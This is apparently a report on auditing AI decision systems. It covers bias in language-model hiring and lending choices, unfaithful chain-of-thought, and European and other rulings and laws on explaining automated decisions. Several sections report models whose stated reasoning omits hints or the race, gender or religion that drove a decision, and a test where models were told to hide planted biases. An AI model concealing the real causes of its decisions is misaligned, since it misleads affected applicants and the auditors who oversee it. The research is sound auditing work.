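In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how much auditors learn from reading a model's activations without changing them. An investigating program first collected examples of surprising behaviour from language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

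Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI system the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that translate activations into readable descriptions did not improve its predictions. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output usually mentioned both the cause and the effect, but stated a causal link between them in 0.6% of cases. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. The experiment excluded interventions on activations because they could reveal the answer directly. Auditors therefore have good reason to treat a description of what a model encodes as a lead to follow up.

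### Hiring decisions by language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an intervention to reduce bias in hiring. They asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts were short and simple, this instruction was enough to give candidates of different races nearly equal chances.

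The researchers then added details that a real employer might include. Adding a description of Meta's company culture from its careers page increased the gap between Black and white candidates in Mistral Small, an open model, from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text did not change this.

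Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from separate short, artificial scenarios. They then moved the activations to the midpoint along these directions at every layer while the model processed the résumés. In the four open models they edited, the gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé had no name and the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. Because the directions came from different texts, the results are strong evidence that the models had used information about race to choose candidates.

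The edit reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a percentage point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. However, the method requires access to a model's activations, which an employer renting a closed model over the internet does not have.

Newer models have produced different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. The figures below are the interview rate for white-sounding names minus the rate for Black-sounding names.

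| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

For comparison, a field experiment with real employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white-sounding names. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white candidates. GPT-5.4-mini also showed no significant gap between men and women.

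That is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, switched off the reasoning of the GPT-5 models, and did not describe the company's culture or limit how many candidates could pass. Adding those details brought bias back in the 2025 experiments. Deployers should test a model with the prompt they actually use.

The result also depends on which decision an auditor tests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. All five estimated more for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. Some of this gap came from wording, because the male versions included terms such as "technical" where the female ones had "understanding". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the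 estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. An audit limited to interview decisions could find a slight advantage for women and miss a lower salary offer.

### Reasons that omit the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An employer who reads this reasoning could still miss bias in the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models whose decisions showed clear bias and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in the reasoning.

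Researchers had seen this in other tasks. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors slipped irrelevant cues into prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Their experiment became the standard test of whether stated reasons are faithful. A researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. The measure is

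faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

Anthropic's 2025 study applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open models and found rates from 40% to 90%. Overall, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 switched answers (70%). Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

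Part of the improvement comes from differences in measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, and Young attributes the difference to more obvious hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers in a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Models acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key in 79% of cases, but reminders of their own supposed earlier answer in only 36%.

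*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test, with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance. The paper also proposes a training method to make reasoning more faithful.

Even faithful reasoning may never reach the affected person, such as a refused applicant who receives only the final answer. Young searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning but in only 29% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55% of cases the hint appeared only in the reasoning.

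Hints in exam questions are some distance from decisions about people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unmentioned influences in hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
2. The program writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the feature and one that plays it down or reverses it.
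3. It submits both versions and tests whether approvals differ by more than chance would explain.
4. It discards the feature if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

In all seven models they tested, the program found influences that the reasoning mostly left out.

| Model | Decision | Feature | Change in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
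| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Minority religion instead of majority religion | +3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Signs of good English | +4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Knowledge of Spanish | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | University | Female instead of male | +4.3 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the religious effect amounts to about 92 more approvals in 2,500 applications. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern in one version and acceptable in the other. An applicant who was refused would have seen an ordinary reason for the decision.

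When Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases, the program detected 85% of those that they had told a model to hide, and never reported one that the model stated openly. However, it can only test features that someone or something has suggested, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair. Knowledge of Spanish may be relevant to some jobs, although the job description in this test did not mention it. As with the postcode, a person has to judge whether the influence is acceptable.

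A model that mentions a characteristic may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counted this as disclosure and discarded the feature, even where it might still have affected the decision.

A model's stated reasoning is more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, as in difficult mathematics. A model can choose between two résumés without stating any reasoning, and can produce a plausible justification for either choice. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises Anthropic's conclusion that reading the reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

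Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether a specific change to the prompt would have changed their own answers. The models became substantially better at this, including on types of prompt not seen in training. For a decision such as an interview or a loan, however, a deployer can test this directly by changing the prompt and running the model again.

None of these hiring or reasoning studies covers models released after spring 2026. The results for GPT-5.4-mini suggest that developers can reduce a well-known bias in simple tests, but there is little evidence yet on whether the newest models are better at disclosing less familiar biases.

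### How much access auditors need

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. They distinguish several levels of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of different answers.
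- White-box access covers the weights and activations, and lets the auditor retrain the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results.

They argue mainly that nobody can try every possible input, so the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of. A model may pass simple tests for discrimination and still have a bias that appears elsewhere, as the hiring experiments later confirmed. A developer who knows the test in advance can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

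*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. An auditor can use the same method on any type of model and test it before anyone relies on it. The results are also certain to reflect how the system behaves on the inputs tested, a certainty that many explanations lack. The two papers are compatible on this point, since a minimum doesn't rule out further access. Google went further while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

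Later evidence supports each side on different questions. Researchers discovered the hiring biases and showed that the stated reasons omitted them using only black-box access, but they needed white-box access to edit the race and gender directions. The three activation-reading tools failed, which weakens the argument that looking inside a model will give auditors better explanations, at least with current tools. But the hospital software shows the value of outside-the-box access, because its fault was the choice to predict costs instead of illness.

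Developers object that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's computers without copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room under a legal duty of confidentiality. This would cost more than a set of test queries, so it makes most sense for systems that affect many people.

Independence matters as well as access, because an organisation that audits itself can choose tests and explanations that make a biased model look harmless. Günther and colleagues cite research that supports this concern.

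Courts may settle some disputes over access. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. If the case proceeds, the applicants' experts could ask for data and documents that no single applicant could obtain.

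At the invented lender, an auditor could find the 60-point deduction by submitting two test applications that differ only in postcode. The weights and source code would add nothing to that. To find the 30-point gap, the auditor would need to know where past applicants lived and which group they belonged to. To judge the deduction, the auditor would need to know how often borrowers from those postcodes had repaid.

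## European rulings and fines on automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

Since 2018, the GDPR has let anyone in the EU ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision that affects them. Between 2023 and 2026, courts and data protection authorities worked out which decisions this right covers and how much a company must reveal.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought some of the first important cases. They sued in Amsterdam, where the companies responsible for their data were based. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know what they were accused of doing. Uber replied that employees had reviewed each case. If so, Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

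In 2021 a district court largely accepted Uber's account of the part its employees played in decisions about drivers. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their part had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decisions were made. The court also applied the rules on automated decisions to software that allocated work and set pay, and to Ola's scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Both companies had to tell drivers the main factors in these decisions and the role each factor played. The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold this information.

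*Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis of these and other European cases, concludes that human review does not count if the reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. It also argues that being flagged or ranked lower affects a driver's future enough to fall under Article 22, but missing out on one ride does not. This makes sense for a single ride, but a driver who keeps missing out loses as much income as one with a low ranking. The paper accepts that a series of small automated steps can add up to a decision.

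In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the reasons for its decisions about them, and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

### When a score is a decision

Uber ran the software and closed the accounts itself, but in lending, a credit bureau usually calculates the score and a bank refuses the loan. The 2014 German ruling on SCHUFA showed that this division could leave applicants without an explanation from either.

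The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and weights secret and said its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner would not intervene, so the woman went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

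The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all the conditions of Article 22:

- **A decision:** the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Solely automated:** SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data.
- **A significant effect:** according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

A credit bureau therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score that the lender "draws strongly" on. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not get an explanation from the bureau, and the lender would generally have none to give.

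The judgment also settled that Article 22 bans automated decisions rather than merely letting people object to them, so it applies even if nobody complains. A bureau whose scores lenders rely on this heavily must therefore qualify for one of the article's exceptions, such as a law that authorises the decision. Germany had a law on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulated how scores were used and not how they were calculated.

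The CJEU took its claim about how banks use credit scores from the Wiesbaden court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Other cases depend on whether the lender involved uses them the same way. Suppose a lender buys its scores from a bureau. If it refuses everyone below 450 points, the bureau has made the decision. If its staff also read bank statements and approve a third of the people below 450, it is uncertain whether the bureau has made the decision, because the CJEU did not specify how often a lender has to follow the score.

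### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The next case was about what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court called CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a credit risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy.

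In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour. Dun & Bradstreet had told her little except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her also indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. The judgment was final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough.

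CK then sued the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert to list what she should receive and asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to it. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

| Information | Expert's list | The CJEU's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CK's own data | Included | She can demand it under another part of Article 15 |
| The mathematical formula | Included | A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and the agency need not disclose the full algorithm |
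| The value assigned to her for each factor | Included | Not expressly required |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | Included | Not expressly required |
| Other scores calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rule | Included | If they contain other people's data, an authority or court must see them first and decide what she may have |
| How different data would have changed the result | Not included | The Vienna court could find this sufficient |

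The CJEU required the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a complicated system does not excuse a company from giving one. A detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it.

The judges compared the GDPR's wording in several languages. Some versions emphasise that the information required by Article 15 must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important or intelligible. The court decided that the versions complement each other. It also reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. It concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

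This ruling largely settled the academic dispute that began in 2016. Wachter and her co-authors had stressed that the GDPR's preamble could not create a duty to explain automated decisions, but the CJEU found the duty in Article 15, which it interpreted using the preamble. The court's test resembles the one Selbst and Powles proposed.

The judgment is less clear about the minimum an explanation must contain. In one passage, the court wrote that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release isn't binding, but a list of inputs alone would hardly describe a procedure. For the invented lender's applicant, a good answer might be: "We deducted 60 points for each of two missed payments. With one missed payment, you would have scored 460 and we would have approved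 the loan."

If the Vienna court confirms that there were two scores, Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain why the one it showed CK was so different from the one that led to the refusal. She could not have learned anything about the bad score from a counterfactual based on the good one.

The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. It also ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

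### National courts apply the rulings

The Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade body for credit agencies on 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment, to offer talks on a code of conduct.

On 28 May the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another complaint, from December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had sent the complainant three pages of information and denied that it made automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that the agency had given other companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018. The agency claimed trade secrecy and had to justify that claim, but it did not identify the secrets or submit them to the court, despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its procedure.

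In September 2025 the Austrian authority went further with another agency, KSV1870, after an energy company rejected a man's online application. The authority's ban, which covers only this man, prohibits KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

Other courts have made it harder to use the right. In April 2025 a Munich court held in *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025) that general scoring, done without knowledge of a particular contract partner, is not an automated decision. The Nuremberg appeal court took a similar view in June in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), holding that a lender's decision must depend substantially on the score and that an abstract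 risk of influence is not enough. But another Bavarian court ordered a credit bureau to pay a woman 3,000 euros in damages in 2025, though it dismissed most of her claims.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed the stricter approach on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments, and software can automatically refuse them these options. A lower court thought it was enough that scores usually mattered in such decisions. The credit agency objected that a possible contribution to some unspecified decision was not enough. The higher court overturned the judgment because nobody had established whether the company had made a specific decision about this man, or how it had affected him.

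The requirement is reasonable in principle, since there are no reasons to explain if no decision was made, but customers may not know that one was. An online shop can leave "pay by invoice" off the list of payment options, so the customer has no refusal letter to show a court. Seven years later, the shop may not have a record either. The CJEU extended the right to cover credit bureaus because applicants could not get the reasons from anyone else, and the stricter rule leaves some applicants in a similar position.

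*Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further Austrian request for a ruling on automatic credit scoring, so the CJEU may have to consider the subject again.

### Fines in Hamburg and the Netherlands

Individuals do not have to prove a case themselves if a data protection authority investigates. On 30 September 2025 the Hamburg authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company it did not name. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) describes the case. Software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, without human involvement. When the applicants asked why, the company did not explain the decisions adequately. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

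The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation submitted to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

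Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The authority says Uber has since ended the violations.

Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reported the fine on 21 August and called it the second-largest under the GDPR. The largest was Meta's, at €1.2 billion. Uber told Reuters it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. It said people now review suspensions, drivers can contest them, and automated systems alone no longer close accounts permanently. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

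Uber's description of its current practice does not answer the complaint about earlier years, though it could matter when a court considers the size of the fine. Uber also denied only that software alone closes accounts *permanently*, while the Dutch authority objected to temporary blocks too. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court considered a temporary block too minor to fall under Article 22, so Uber has an argument to make on appeal. However, even a short block may make it hard for a driver who relies on the app to pay the rent.

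The fine is large enough for other companies to notice, but it gives the drivers neither compensation nor an explanation of why the software flagged them for suspected fraud. The Hamburg case suggests that smaller companies have less to fear.

### Whether the explanations are good enough to contest a decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR*, Metikoš argues that the CJEU's 2025 ruling gives people who want to contest decisions a right to understandable explanations, but limits its value by excluding in-depth technical information and introducing a burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets. An earlier study of European cases, *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, found open questions about the right's scope and content and about how to balance it against other interests.

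Langenbucher and Bauer object in *Explaining Credit Scores* that although a consumer may not understand a formula, an expert could examine it and explain it to them or help them sue. If people have no right to the formula, such experts have little to examine. The company also chooses which counterfactuals to provide, and outsiders cannot easily tell what it has left out.

The hypothetical lender could truthfully advise the applicant to earn 500 euros more a month without mentioning the missed payments, even if one of those payments was someone else's. Langenbucher and Bauer suggest that a neutral, probably public, body should inspect the model and produce standardised explanations.

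Their criticism is stronger on counterfactuals than on formulas. The CJEU held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but it did not stop companies from providing one alongside a readable account. A court can also have an expert examine secret material. But someone has to start proceedings first, and few people will do that over a phone contract. CK won her case in 2019 and was still waiting for an explanation more than five years later.

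In *The explanation dialogues*, a small study, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts sample explanations of a bank's automated loan decision. The samples used common technical methods, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants with a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and missing important information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts thought compliance depended largely on whether an explanation helped people to exercise their rights, which is close to the CJEU's test.

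The group is too small to show how most lawyers would judge these methods, and the experts did not need the explanations to contest a decision about themselves. But they work on law and AI, so an ordinary applicant would probably not find the material easier.

The words "actually applied" in the CJEU's ruling create another difficulty, because they seem to require explanations to be faithful to the model. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them, especially faithfulness. A lender that sends an applicant LIME's approximation of its model may therefore be describing principles it did not apply. A counterfactual is safer because the lender can check it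 against the model itself.

Górski would still consider such an answer inadequate. He distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which he relates to the distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery and the context of justification. In his examples, a bank explains that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, or that it would have approved the same person at 50. These explanations might help the bank meet the CJEU's standard, but they do not justify considering age at all. He calls this kind of compliance a "regulatory fiction" and therefore wants the right to cover justification too.

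The ruling only partly supports him. It requires the company to explain how it reached the result, and does not expressly require it to defend each factor. However, the CJEU based the right on people's ability to contest decisions, and someone who objects to the use of age needs to know why the bank uses it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, national laws that permit automated scoring must also require appropriate statistical methods and prevent discrimination. A company must therefore be able to justify its model to a regulator, even if it doesn't include the justification in a letter.

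### The case that the rulings are workable

In *Right to explanation*, Radtke is more optimistic than these critics and argues that companies can comply without publishing their algorithms, by giving counterfactuals or letting people make limited use of the decision-making tool. If a dispute depends on the algorithm itself, a court can examine it without showing it to the other side. He notes that the CJEU suggested counterfactuals in an unusual case, where a high score seemed to have led to a refusal, but he expects them to be useful in other cases too.

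SCHUFA's recent history supports his view on cost. The bureau defended the secrecy of its weights for years, but it now shows consumers their points. It can evidently do this and stay in business, at least with a model this simple.

Limited access would also address the problem of flattering counterfactuals. It resembles Huang and Grote's proposal to let people put their own questions to a model. On the hypothetical lender's web page, an applicant who suspects that a missed payment is not theirs could test the decision without it, see the refusal change to an approval, and know that a correction is worth requesting. However, limiting the number of attempts would not protect a formula this short, because competitors could reconstruct it from four well-chosen attempts.

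## Duties to explain written into new laws, 2024 to 2027

In 2025, the EU's highest court recognised a right to an explanation that covers decisions software makes alone and scores that a lender follows almost automatically. Several newer laws also apply when an employee uses a score to make the decision. Some of them require much less than the court did, and Australia's does not require an explanation to the individual.

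| Law and start date | What triggers it | What the affected person gets | Deadline | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86: 2 August 2026 on paper | A decision with serious effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk system | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Critical infrastructure, cases that other EU law covers | National authorities |
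| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8): 20 November 2026 | A credit check that involves automated processing | On request, an explanation, a chance to respond and a human review | None | Mortgages, most loans above 100,000 euros | National authorities and courts |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11: 2 December 2026 | A decision about a platform worker that software makes or supports | An explanation and a contact person, plus written reasons for blocks and withheld pay | Reasons by the day a block starts, reply to a request for review within two weeks | Some self-employed workers | Data protection authorities and courts |
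| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D: February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest | None in these articles | Every decision with meaningful human involvement | Data protection regulator and courts |
| Colorado, SB 26-189: 1 January 2027 | An adverse decision that a computed output materially influenced | A plain account of the decision and the software's role, correction of data, human review | 30 days for the account | Fraud prevention, most health care, many insurers | Attorney general only |
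| California, privacy regulations: 1 January 2027 | A significant decision in which software replaces human judgement | Notice beforehand, details of the result on request, and an opt-out or an appeal | 45 days for requests | Smaller businesses, most data that lenders hold | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Australia, Privacy Act: 10 December 2026 | Software makes a decision with significant effects, or contributes substantially to one | A general statement in the privacy policy | Standing duty | Most small businesses | Privacy commissioner |

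### When the AI Act's right begins

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and limits. Article 26(11) applies to the systems listed in Annex III, which include software for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. A deployer that uses one of these systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. A person who suffers a serious adverse decision can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations", in the words of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

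Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that the GDPR's right comes first. Article 86 therefore matters most when the GDPR's right doesn't apply because an employee actually assessed the case.

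Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, although the exceptions in the Act's timetable make this hard to tell. The timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, makes that the general start date and then lists exceptions, which legislators extended in July, partly because technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so this postponement does not cover it.

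A deployer could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so no system would legally be high-risk before then. The argument isn't conclusive, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules start on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its developer and deployer only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. On a literal reading, a lender that refuses someone in December 2026 owes no explanation under Article 86, and a lender that never redesigns its scorecard may never owe one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

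*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. That date still seems correct, but hardly anyone is likely to benefit from the right before December 2027. A court could read Article 111(2) more narrowly, as a concession to developers who would otherwise have to rebuild old products. Oddly, the right to ask for an explanation also starts 16 months before the duty to tell people that software took part in a decision.

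Enforcement is also incomplete. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks product safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported after the July amendment that several countries had yet to appoint authorities for some AI systems. The Act sets maximum fines for many breaches, but not specifically for a breach of Article 86, so each country has to set its own penalty for failing to give an explanation.

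The amendment made it easier to look for bias. Developers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Before, the Act allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. The invented lender could now check its postcode deduction and find that it takes 30 more points from one ethnic group than from another, but the new rule does not require the lender to check.

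### Infrastructure and medical devices

Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers the safety components of critical infrastructure. These systems usually control equipment rather than make decisions about particular people. But if software protects an overloaded grid by cutting power to one district, a resident there who depends on a home dialysis machine has no right under Article 86 to learn why the software chose that district. The grid's operators, however, will have a right to usable information about the system under Article 13 from December 2027.

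The July amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient does not count. A model that sets the chlorine dose to keep water safe would qualify, but one that schedules the pumps to save electricity would not, even if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water pressure. Developers define the intended purpose, so they have some influence over whether the strict rules apply.

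Most AI medical devices fall under a different list, Annex I, and the high-risk rules for them start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 covers only Annex III, so a patient who wants to know why one of these devices suggested a diagnosis must rely on medical law or the GDPR.

### Borrowers and platform workers in the EU

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives refused borrowers a right to an explanation whenever the credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the score. On request, the lender must provide a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can respond and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the borrower without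 delay whether it relied on automated processing.

Unlike the bank in the German SCHUFA case of 2014, the lender must provide the explanation even if it bought the score, so it will have to get enough information from the bureau to do so. Because the law is a directive, each country implements it through its own legislation, and the details may differ.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires platforms to explain any decision that their software makes or supports to the people who find work through them. The platform must also provide a contact person who can discuss the decision with the worker. If it restricts or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must send written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must give a reasoned reply within two weeks.

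Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This includes temporary blocks, like those that led to Uber's Dutch fine. In later cases, drivers won't need to show that a short block was serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

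In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The hypothetical lender could then automate every refusal without having to show why its staff could not read the files. The regulation adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act and two product-safety laws but not the GDPR, because the Article 22 change is in a separate proposal. That proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

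### The United Kingdom

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 of the UK GDPR by replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most fully automated decisions by default. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use special category data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, the deployer must give people information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

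Sargeant, in *Mind the Gap*, identifies three weaknesses in the Act's protection of credit applicants. First, the safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act leaves largely undefined, so lenders have a reason to add a token reviewer. Second, the stronger protection for sensitive data does not cover proxies. If the invented lender deducts 60 points for certain postcodes, it uses no special category data, even if most of the people affected belong to one ethnic group. Third, the required information may be too general to help someone contest a refusal.

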